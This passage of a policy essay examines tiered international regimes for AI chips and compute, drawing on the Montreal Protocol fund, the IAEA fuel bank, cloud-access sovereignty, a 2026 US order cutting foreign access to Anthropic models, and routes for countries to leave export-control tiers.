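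Some benefits increase the dangers that the regime is supposed to reduce, as some civilian nuclear assistance did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sharing AI with more users may give access to people who want to build weapons. It may also affect competition between countries. A country that expects a share of the winner's profits has less reason to race to develop AI, but one that receives the technology itself may get close enough to the leader to think that racing is worthwhile. If sharing makes AI more dangerous overall, countries gain less security by joining.

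Dennis and colleagues expect benefit sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most for national power, so leading states may offer mostly what they can easily spare. That would reduce B for the states that care most about self-determination.

The remaining difficulty is coercion. A powerful state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction in return for an agreement that mainly protected its own lead. For example, if Washington offered to remove the new licence requirement for Brazil once it joined a tiered regime, the "benefit" would only restore what Brazil had recently lost.

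### Why a revocable benefit may deepen dependence

A provider can switch off some benefits at any time, such as cloud access or a model that runs on the provider's servers. Suppose a government moves its clinics, schools and tax offices onto a subsidised American model. Local AI companies lose their best customers, and their engineers go abroad. Losing the model five years later would do far more damage than never having had it.

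The condition for joining shows how this weakens the government's bargaining position. When the state in the illustration joined, x was 0.5 and the promised benefit had an expected value of 5. Suppose x has since fallen to 0.2 because the state has run down its alternatives. Staying out is then worth 2.4 and S is still 2, so the state will remain a member for any expected benefit above 0.4. The provider could take back more than nine-tenths of its original offer, or make new demands of the same value, and the state would still remain a member.

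Conditions can create dependence even if the provider never threatens to withdraw anything. For example, Dennis and colleagues write that a provider could require recipients to use only its cloud services, or forbid them to develop competing models. They also cite the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme for climate projects in developing countries. Many of its technology transfers came with restrictive intellectual-property terms, which made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology to local circumstances.

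Benefits that last, such as trained engineers or a better electricity grid, improve a country's alternatives and so raise x over time. Recipients therefore have reason to prefer them. A provider has reason to prefer benefits it can revoke if it wants to keep its influence or shares O'Keefe's fear of members leaving with what they were given. Binding contributions to a jointly run fund could reduce this conflict, because no single donor could then cut off a recipient.

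### How the Montreal Protocol paid for consent

Such a fund helped bring reluctant states into the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The protocol requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Many of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Rich countries had caused most of the damage. According to Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010), they had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of the CFCs.

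The Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay compliance for ten years to meet its basic domestic needs if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*. The original treaty also promised help with research and subsidies, but many developing countries did not trust that promise. The treaty prohibited members from trading the controlled substances, or products containing them, with countries that stayed out.

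China and India refused to join on these terms. They used few of the chemicals at the time, but they had 35% of the world's population and fast-growing demand. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could raise CFC production to twice its 1986 level even if all four followed the rules.

Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, describe the Chinese government's internal debate over joining the treaty, partly from interviews with officials. The State Planning Commission feared that the treaty would slow economic growth. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried that imported substitutes would close factories that had just opened. But the Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join, because otherwise China could not sell refrigerators made with CFCs in member countries. The ministries agreed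 that China would stay out until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid.

China proposed an international fund at a meeting in Helsinki in 1989, and India lobbied for it. In London in June 1990, the members amended the Montreal Protocol to create an interim Multilateral Fund and strengthen the duty to transfer technology. China ratified the amended treaty in June 1991. India became a party on 19 June 1992, according to Chronicle India's *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*. The members made the Fund permanent the same year.

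This timing suggests the money mattered, because the trade ban had been in the treaty since 1987 and had not persuaded either country by itself. But the ban probably put more pressure on them as more of their trading partners joined, so the dates cannot show how much each incentive contributed. Pfluger thinks both incentives were necessary.

India was the more reluctant of the two. Two-thirds of Indian users of the chemicals were small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to identify, let alone convert. India also feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make, so it demanded the technology itself. The present worry about AI models is similar.

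The Fund did deliver money, though not always on time. Contributions arrived late in the early years, and in December 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts suspected donors of slowing their payments once developing countries had ratified. Chinese officials feared that the money would stop altogether, which was one reason they wanted to phase out the chemicals early.

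China missed its own voluntary targets for 1996 but later met the treaty's first binding limits. By then the Fund had begun to finance whole industries, paying a new instalment each year if the country had met its target. Donors could see results before paying more, and China could plan beyond a single project.

The Multilateral Fund adopted a budget of $160 million for its first three years and $965 million for 2024–26. *Pioneering environmental change*, a page on the Fund's website, reports $4.5 billion in grants and 10,584 approved projects in 144 developing countries. Some delegations at the members' 35th meeting still questioned whether contributions were binding, according to Refindustry, a trade publication.

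This would be harder to copy in a compute regime. The Montreal Protocol required rich and poor countries to give up the same chemicals, with rich countries phasing out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The Fund therefore helped poor countries meet a duty that everyone shared. In a tiered chip regime, the money would compensate poorer countries for a limit that the richest members did not accept themselves.

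The cost of complying with the Protocol was also easier to estimate. A factory could switch to a substitute chemical and keep making refrigerators, and every three years a technical panel calculates how much funding developing countries need. Computing power has no close substitute, and no panel could estimate with similar confidence what Brazil would lose over 20 years by having fewer chips. Pfluger warns that agreements will probably not repeat the Protocol's success unless they balance clearly defined, feasible payments with a threat of sanctions.

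### What has anyone promised for compute?

Dennis and colleagues collected examples of benefit sharing up to early 2025. The table lists the main international ones and separates promises from finance an institution had approved.

| Who | Commitment | Status in their account |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 | A Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which could discuss benefit sharing | A planned forum with no compute budget |
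| United States, 2024 | $100 million for training and wider access to AI in developing countries | Pledge |
| US Export-Import Bank, 2020–23 | Nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology | Approved finance |
| China, 2023 | Support for AI infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries, and access to AI products | Pledge, with no amount given |
| United Kingdom, Canada, United States, Gates Foundation and African partners, 2023 | £80 million for AI and development in Africa | Pledge |
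| Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, 2024 | A $1 billion digital programme in Kenya, including an innovation laboratory | Announced investment |

Dennis and colleagues do not report how much of this money reached recipients, or how much paid for computing power. The Export-Import Bank had at least approved its finance, but this helped foreign customers buy American products rather than giving them compute. Governments had also invested in public computing power for researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Those programmes mostly served rich countries, so they may have widened the gap.

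The United States' $100 million pledge would have bought only about 2,500 to 3,300 H100s, at $30,000 to $40,000 each, even if all of it had been spent on chips. That is less than a tenth of one country's quota under the unenforced diffusion rule. Brazil's AI investment plan of August 2026 is more than four times as large as the American pledge for all developing countries. Dennis and colleagues conclude that none of the initiatives they list is large or inclusive enough to count as a comprehensive global scheme.

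A restricted state would also have reason to discount these promises. Climate Funds Update (2026) reports that governments had pledged $817 million to an international fund for countries damaged by climate change but had paid in only $446 million, or about 55%. Governments may pay more later, and they may keep promises about AI more or less often. Still, given this record, the illustration's p of 0.5 does not seem especially pessimistic.

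### Legitimacy or only compliance?

A government that follows a rule because someone pays it is acting from self-interest. One way to tell whether it also thinks the rule is legitimate is to ask whether it would still comply if the payments stopped. China said in 1996 that it would meet the Montreal Protocol's requirements provided "sufficient funds are made available" and it received the technology it needed. It considered later amendments to the treaty separately, and in the early 2000s it was still holding back from several, mainly because its farmers relied on methyl bromide, a pesticide the members had decided to phase out.

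China also had reasons other than money to comply. Zhao and Ortolano find that the government wanted other countries to see it as responsible, and that its environmental agency wanted more authority. To qualify for grants, China had to create an ozone office, write a national plan and report its use of the chemicals every year. Officials who run such a system for long enough may come to support it for its own sake. Compliance that began with payment could then gain the separate legitimacy that Hurd describes. India, by contrast, joined while its officials still had strong objections, and some Indian critics called the policy "green imperialism".

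Benefits can also add directly to a regime's legitimacy. If Schmidt is right, good results can partly make up for having little say in the rules. Payment helps more when the recipients share control of it. China and India bargained for the Multilateral Fund before they joined the Montreal Protocol, and developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that approves the fund's projects. If the United States alone ran a chip fund of the same size, Malaysia might receive as much money but would have no vote on how to spend it.

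In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect benefit sharing to strengthen American and Chinese power. They argue that earlier schemes rarely reduced imbalances of power. For example, developing countries that supplied genetic material for medical research often did not receive the resulting products. They suggest that India could use its large market for AI services to demand better terms for other countries too. That would resemble the bargaining over ozone, but India might instead follow the United Arab Emirates and negotiate only for itself.

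A more basic objection is that leading states may already owe some of what they are offering. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. One of their arguments draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which recognises a right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. If they are right, a state that offers these benefits only to countries that accept a lower tier is attaching a condition to something it already owes them.

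Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the human-rights argument is strongest where people lack necessities such as food or health care, and weakens once they have them. It therefore more clearly supports a claim to AI that a clinic needs than a claim to a cluster for training frontier models. They also distinguish the right to benefit from a technology from the right to a say in how it is governed. Brazil, for example, could receive every benefit it was owed and still object that other governments had chosen its tier.

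## Can cloud and model access replace owning chips?

Leading states could let restricted ones use computing power without letting them have the chips. A Brazilian hospital that wants software to read X-rays can pay for a finished model or rent machines in Virginia. If such access meets most needs, a limit on chips harms a country much less than critics fear. But whoever keeps the hardware can also cut off access to it, and in June 2026 the United States government ordered a company to cut off its foreign users.

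### Four arrangements

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty over AI infrastructure as operational control. A country has this control if it can observe its systems, make decisions about them, check those decisions and act on them without relying too heavily on outsiders. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. A country's place in that range depends largely on how it gets its computing power.

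A user of a finished model sends text to a company's servers and gets an answer back, and the company can see both. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requires customer data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most providers let customers fine-tune a model, or adjust it with extra examples. But the provider usually keeps the weights, and only the provider can build a successor.

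A customer that rents chips abroad runs its own software on them, so it can train a new model and take the weights home. The cloud company knows who the customer is and how much computing power it uses, and can turn the machines off.

A foreign-owned data centre inside the country works the same way for its customers, but the host government also has authority over it and can send inspectors or require an audit before a large training run. The operator's own government may have legal power over the data centre too.

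A country has the most control when the state or a local company owns the chips, but American rules still apply to the chips after the sale. WilmerHale explains that the remote access rule covers anyone who possesses the hardware, and that switching the hardware to a prohibited use counts as a new transfer. A Malaysian state company that bought its chips years ago would therefore need an American licence before it could rent a large cluster to a Chinese firm.

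| | Finished model | Chips rented abroad | Foreign-owned data centre at home | Nationally owned chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the work? | The provider | The cloud company, at least who uses how much | The operator, to the same extent, and host inspectors | The owner and its government |
| Who can change the terms? | The provider or its government | The cloud company, if the contract allows, or its government | The operator, its government or the host | The owner and its government; the supplier's government can forbid some uses |
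| Who can cut access? | The provider, at once | The cloud company, at once | The operator, at once, or the host | Nobody at a distance, with today's chips; suppliers can refuse replacements |
| Who can train a new model? | Only the provider | The customer, within the capacity it rents | The customer, within the capacity it rents | The owner, within the capacity it has |

A country that rents chips instead of using a finished model can train its own models, but its risk of being suddenly cut off stays high until it owns the machines. Renting may be enough for a government that wants a good Swahili language model, but probably not for one that expects a dispute with the United States.

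### Who owns and supplies the compute

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, whose earlier census identified the Compute North and South, studied control more directly in *AI Compute Sovereignty*. They divided the question into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They examined nine leading public cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the world market. ITPro reports that they counted 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips.

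A country can do well on one level and badly on another. Malaysia has a great deal of compute on its territory, but that doesn't show who controls it. Maria Monica Wihardja, the economist in Singapore, told CNA that ownership of the region's data centres is so complex, with owners ranging from pension funds to major cloud companies, that it is hard to tell who is in charge. A French provider such as OVHcloud can keep its data centres in France and under French ownership but still depend on an American chip designer. Buying chips instead of renting them therefore gives a country ownership but doesn't secure its supply.

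*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* concludes that building data centres locally doesn't guarantee sovereignty over them. American companies operate 48% of the foreign projects in its dataset, weighted by investment, though the paper calls this an initial estimate. Both the United States and China have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. If a hospital in São Paulo keeps its records in a local data centre run by an American company, an American court could still order the company to hand them over. Washington can also use American operators to regulate chips that have already left the country, which is hard to do with an export licence alone.

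Companies have noticed that governments want more control. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* describes how large technology firms now sell "sovereignty as a service", and quotes the head of Nvidia as saying that every country needs sovereign AI. He may be right, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the chips.

### What a country saves by renting

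Renting chips through the cloud makes economic sense for countries that would use their own only part of the time. Suppose owning a chip costs $1 for every hour of its life, busy or idle, counting the purchase, the building and the electricity, while a cloud company rents out the same chip for $2.50 an hour. Renting is then cheaper for anyone who would keep the chip busy less than 40% of the time. A country with few AI developers might well use it less than that. The cloud company also bears the risk that the chip goes out of date.

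The World Bank calls compute highly tradable across borders and advises governments to weigh the costs and benefits before promoting data centres at home. Whyman (2025) argues in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum* that sovereign controls on cloud computing raise costs, slow growth and make economies less competitive. Data centres also need water and electricity that some countries lack.

Renting is usually faster too. Matthias Hendrichs, the adviser to AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that he expected delays of months for new projects by companies with Chinese links after the November rule. Meanwhile, a developer in Singapore could open an account with an American cloud company.

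Suppliers have their own reason to prefer renting, because they can oversee it. A government cannot easily learn what happens to a chip after export, but a cloud company can check who its customer is, notice an unusually large training run and stop it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) therefore proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips and unregulated providers, while monitored, subsidised cloud access would keep more users visible to auditors. If he is right, a tiered regime could safely let a restricted country rent far more computing power than the country is allowed to buy.

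### What a country gives up

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues for cloud access from the American side, on the grounds that easy access can make developers more reliant on American software and reduce their incentive to build their own with less American oversight. Restricted states complain about almost exactly this. The oversight that makes the supplier more willing to offer access also makes the customer less willing to depend on it.

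Cloud computing creates two effects at once, which Ereli takes from the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Whoever runs the hub of a network can watch everything that passes through it (the panopticon effect) and can shut chosen users out (the chokepoint effect). Farrell and Newman's examples include SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

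Price is currently a weaker objection because models have become much cheaper to use. But the World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, and a customer that has built its systems around one provider has little power to bargain if prices rise. Chinese providers offer some competition, though a country that switches to them would rely on services under Chinese rather than US jurisdiction.

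The skills local engineers develop depend heavily on the kind of access their country uses. Engineers who only send questions to a finished model will not learn how to train one. Those who rent a cluster do learn this, although they get less practice building and running data centres. The loss of local skills is therefore a much stronger objection to replacing owned chips with finished models than to replacing them with rented chips.

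Customers of finished models also have no say in which models companies build or how those models behave. In June 2026, after talks with the American government, Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that blocked one way around its safeguards. The company acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Programmers in Nairobi got a somewhat less useful product because of a negotiation in which nobody represented them. A country that trained its own model could make that trade-off for itself, provided the model was good enough to be worth using.

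### Rental is within reach of the rules too

The remote access rule seems to favour renting. Hendrichs told CNA that companies renting from an American cloud provider would be less affected than organisations that want to own their chips, such as telecoms companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects.

But the rule also shows that Washington is willing to control rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security could extend its limit on large-scale rental to Indonesian companies just by changing the list of nationalities, provided that American courts accept its authority over rental. The Bureau has also given itself a quicker tool, a provision described by WilmerHale that lets it tell individual companies they need a licence to send specified items to certain persons or destinations.

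Renters will probably lose some privacy as well. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not give a supplier enough information to verify compliance, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Data-centre operators therefore have a strong incentive to ask customers who they are and whom they serve, and a Thai start-up with no Chinese connection may have to prove that it has none.

### Did anyone withhold a 2026 model by nationality?

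On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5, the American government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

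Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. So the order discriminated by nationality from the start, but in practice foreigners were worse off than Americans only during the last few days.

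The government issued the order because it feared that hostile users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same software flaws, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Either way, nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous, because a method of bypassing safeguards works just as well for an American criminal. The government may have chosen nationality as the criterion because export-control law gave it power over foreigners' access, rather than because it thought Americans were safe.

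The interruption did little damage, since few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* describes the larger problem as a shift from predictable export controls to sudden withdrawal of a service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also calls the order an escalation. If the order had come two years later, with tax offices and clinics running on the model, the same 19-day interruption could have done serious damage.

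### Limits based on dangerous capabilities

Most other restrictions on 2026 models used different criteria. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to some cybersecurity customers and then to other paying users (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers (Xataka, *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo*, 2026). The American government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). None of these reports describes a rule that excluded users because of their country.

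Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, is harder to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic limited it to chosen partners because the model could find security flaws better than most people. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the core group of partners was 12 American technology companies, and that British authorities were testing the model while EU authorities had almost no insight into it. American banks also had access before European ones. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026), a Reuters report, says Anthropic planned to add British and European banks after checks that the rollout would be secure.

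The criterion was trust, but the result looked much like a ranking of countries. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, told The Parliament Magazine, in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, that Europe could not depend on outside companies or decisions to protect its own weaknesses. Another person quoted there gave a reason based on conduct, saying that Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record and the EU's AI Office did not. According to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, American officials had also blocked wider distribution on security grounds.

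The European Union did make progress toward access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that by 1 June Anthropic was preparing to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission had already warned it would secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. Companies want to sell in a market as large as the EU's, so the threat was credible in a way that one from Kenya would not have been.

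A limit based on capability is easier to defend than one based on nationality, because a user can in principle qualify by showing that it needs the tool and can protect it. But this defence depends on someone checking how companies choose users. Xataka points out that companies now decide whom to trust by criteria no outsider can audit, and that restricting a model also helps protect their competitive advantage.

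### Guaranteed fuel in place of enrichment

Governments have tried a similar approach with nuclear fuel. They sought to guarantee supplies of low-enriched uranium, which fuels most power reactors, so that countries would not want their own enrichment plants, which can also make bomb material. According to the UN record, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the General Assembly that countries that master enrichment become "de facto nuclear-weapons-capable States". He wanted some form of multinational control over the fuel cycle.

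The idea of a shared fuel supply is older than the IAEA. In his Atoms for Peace speech, President Eisenhower proposed that states contribute uranium to a common store (Rauf 2015). ElBaradei revived the subject in 2003, and about a dozen proposals followed within four years. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel bank, on condition that the IAEA raise another $100 million. By May 2009 the agency had raised that amount in contributions or pledges from the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway. Kazakhstan offered to host the bank.

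Many of the intended beneficiaries objected. According to Arms Control Association's *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA*, ElBaradei assured the IAEA's board in June 2009 that no country would give up any right by endorsing the fuel bank or buying from it, but several members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, still opposed the plan. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009) quotes delegations that would not support anything that could "endanger their inalienable and sovereign right" to their own fuel cycle.

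Few of these countries had enrichment plants, but they fought for the right to build them because a right would outlast a supply arrangement. A country that gave up enrichment in return for fuel would have trouble recovering what it gave up if the fuel stopped coming. The offer also risked adding another inequality to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since countries that already enriched uranium would keep their plants. In a statement that the United Nations (2009) circulated, Non-Aligned countries insisted on peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Although the bank was voluntary, its main sponsor openly favoured multinational control of the fuel cycle, so governments could reasonably suspect that he would later cite the bank as proof that no country needed its own plant.

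The board approved the bank in December 2010, after stressing that it would add to countries' existing rights and would not limit their choices. A country can buy from it only if four conditions hold:

- Its supply of fuel for a power plant has broken down.
- It cannot get fuel from the market, another government or any other source.
- It has a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA and complies with it.
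- It has signed a supply agreement and paid the full cost of replacing what it takes.

Some supplier states also wanted the IAEA to seek their consent before passing on uranium they had supplied. The agency's staff objected that a guarantee that depended on a supplier's consent would not be credible. Rauf agrees, and urges suppliers to accept the agency's criteria in place of their own.

The IAEA signed an agreement with Kazakhstan in August 2015. The agency owns the uranium and has jurisdiction over it, and it leases the building for one euro a year. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, Russia's state nuclear company promised the agency that shipments could cross Russian territory without interference. According to the IAEA, the bank began operating in October 2019, 13 years after Buffett's offer, and holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for three years.

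No country is known to have used the IAEA's fuel bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites a statement from the plant at the site that nobody had asked for fuel since the bank opened. The bank is a form of insurance, so the lack of requests could mean that the fuel market works well. It is hard to credit the bank with stopping any country from enriching uranium, though nobody can count the enrichment plants that governments decided not to build because the bank reassured them.

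Guaranteed use of a finished AI model is the closest match to guaranteed nuclear fuel, because it gives a country the product but not the means to make more. Guaranteed rental of chips is closer to a share in someone else's enrichment plant. Either guarantee would be harder to keep than the fuel bank's, because an AI chip can fall well behind newer ones within a few years, while low-enriched uranium keeps for many. A supplier can also suddenly cut off access to a model on a foreign server, whereas a reactor can keep running on fuel it has already received.

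A reserve of compute would also be expensive. Donors gave the fuel bank $150 million, which covered its first ten years of operation, according to the IAEA. The same sum would buy 3,750 to 5,000 H100s at $30,000 to $40,000 each, with nothing left for a building, electricity or replacements.

### Terms that would make access firmer

Supply could be guaranteed in practice only if someone other than the original supplier could provide the computing power. An international body might own clusters in several countries, publish its conditions in advance and release capacity without the chip-making states' consent. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* similarly proposes that countries unable to afford a full AI industry pool enough computing power to make their dependence reversible. Such a reserve would need enough capacity to keep hospitals and tax offices running on an open-weight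 model while their governments looked for another provider, but not enough to train a frontier model.

Advance notice would give customers time to switch suppliers. The June order gave Anthropic's customers none, whereas the remote access rule gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence. A supplier cannot wait 90 days if a model is helping someone attack a power grid, so an agreement would need an emergency exception. It could let the supplier suspend the dangerous function at once for users of every nationality, while ordinary services continued. Notice also does little for a customer whose software works with only one model. Brookings (2026) recommends that governments use several suppliers and write portability into their purchasing rules, which they can do without anyone's permission.

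An independent panel, outside the control of the supplier's government, could review cut-offs. It could require a stated reason within days, hear the affected country and order the supplier to restore access if the reason was inadequate. The panel would need a standard to apply. Anthropic has proposed one for methods of bypassing safeguards, which scores how much capability a method adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. American companies are drafting this standard, so restricted states would probably want to help write it before they accepted its results.

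An agreement should also say what customers may do with the compute. For a country that wants to develop its own AI, the most valuable term would be the right to train models up to a stated size and keep the weights. A health ministry would care more about limits on the supplier's access to its data. The IAEA fuel bank is a partial precedent, since Kazakhstan let the agency have jurisdiction over uranium on Kazakh soil. A country hosting an international cluster could similarly agree not to search or seize the data in it, though the operating company's nationality would still matter.

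Contracts with companies alone cannot secure these terms. Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers in June and still cut them off on the day the order arrived. Only a binding promise from the American government would have protected them, and governments seldom make such promises without something in return. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that countries could deter a cut-off by controlling critical minerals, cheap energy or a market too large to lose. It warns that a country may have only one chance to use this leverage, because providers will then look for other partners.

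## Can a country move up a tier, and can tiers expire?

Even a country with guaranteed access to rented chips would want to know how long it has to stay in a lower tier. Three mechanisms could limit that time. Graduation moves a country to a less restricted tier once it meets stated conditions. A sunset term ends a restriction on a set date unless someone renews it. Under periodic review, the regime reconsiders each country's placement at fixed intervals and publishes its reasons. As part of this review, the country can appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

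Suppose Indonesia passes a strict export-control law and starts prosecuting smugglers. Without a way to move up a tier, it stays restricted, and its neighbours learn that reform brings no benefit. Sunset terms keep restrictions from continuing by default. Nothing Haiti did with chips, for instance, could have moved it out of the diffusion rule's bottom tier. If the restriction expired every two years, officials would have to justify renewing it. Reviews and appeals catch mistakes between those dates, such as blaming Thailand for servers that passed through another country.

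A regime needs more than one of these mechanisms. If it had only a sunset clause, it could renew the same list every two years without telling Indonesia what to change to move up a tier.

### The diffusion rule's two routes to more chips

A country in the diffusion rule's middle group could get more chips in two ways, and neither led to the top tier.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a country could have doubled its cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents by signing an agreement with Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that officials would have presumed approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap, and after that their policy would have been to refuse them.

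Alternatively, a company could become an approved data-centre operator with its own allocation. The rule "strongly encouraged" the company to get an assurance from its own government first (Harithas, 2025, *The AI Diffusion Framework*). Four American departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) then had to approve the application, and they would have looked closely at whether the company had cut its suppliers' ties to China. Harithas points out that cutting these ties was expensive for the many companies that had bought cheap Chinese networking equipment, whereas large cloud companies from the top tier already met most of the requirements.

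Harithas compares the tiers to travel classes, where a company could upgrade to business class but "first-class is off-limits". He accepts that few countries in the middle group were ever likely to build leading AI, but thinks it is much worse to tell a country that it may not try. The Carnegie Endowment likewise found no mention in the rule of countries moving into the favoured group. It recommended that any replacement say openly that countries could move up, partly so that the policy would not seem designed to exclude the Global South permanently.

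The United States never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how generous either route would have been in practice. Both are now closed. The November 2026 rule abolished the approved status for data centres and the national caps. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes, however, that an older, general programme for approved buyers survives.

### Is there a way off the November 2026 list?

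The remote access rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule explains how the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list and what may happen to a country that tolerates evasion, but it gives no condition for leaving the list and no expiry date. The detailed accounts in National Law Review, A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) don't give either one.

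Officials consider a country's export controls and its cooperation with the Bureau when they decide individual applications, which is the closest thing to a condition for moving up a tier. If Malaysia improved its controls, Malaysian companies might get licences more often, but they would still have to apply for them.

A&O Shearman report that officials presume approval for countries in the older Groups D:1 and D:4, unless a stricter rule applies. The five new countries get no such presumption. Oddly, an application from Bahrain, which was on one of the older lists in 2025, would therefore start from a better position than one from Singapore.

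Even a willing government would struggle to know what to fix. The Bureau gives the same reason for all five countries, a high risk of diversion, but their underlying problems seem to differ. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Hindustan Times that the four Southeast Asian countries had been hubs for chips bound for China or rented to Chinese laboratories. The White House had said that a Chinese developer trained a leading model on servers in Thailand. Fedasiuk called Brazil "the outlier" and suggested that Washington may worry about its weak rules on disclosing who runs a company. If he is right, Brazil needs a register of company owners, while Thailand needs to check who rents its servers. But he was guessing about Brazil, and governments should not have to rely on press interviews to learn their exit conditions.

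Another difficulty is that Washington could judge Malaysia on how well it tracks chips while holding records that Malaysia needs to do so. Malaysia had its own rules on exporting and transshipping American AI chips before Washington listed it. But its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The Bureau collects some of this information through suppliers' monthly reports on chips for American-owned companies, which give the buyer, the destination and the quantity.

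A fair graduation agreement would therefore have to give the restricted country data and enough time, as well as conditions. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose the controlled chips they import, but does not expect to introduce its data-centre bill until 2027. One analyst quoted there points out that many operators have promised their clients confidentiality, and that those who only rent out buildings may not know who uses the machines inside.

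Malaysia might refuse some conditions, however quickly meeting them would move it up a tier. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts the rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from elsewhere. If Washington made such limits a condition of moving up, Malaysia would at least know what it was refusing.

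Under American law, a foreign company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist, can follow a set procedure to ask to be removed or to have its entry changed, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains. Malaysia has no such procedure for seeking better treatment and has to rely on diplomacy and the public comment period.

### Computer exports in the 1990s

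The United States had already sorted countries into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers in the 1990s. The Clinton administration announced the tiers in October 1995, and they took effect in January 1996. The administration assigned each country to a tier based on how likely it thought the country was to use the computers for weapons or pass them on. It set the performance limits partly by what buyers could soon get elsewhere.

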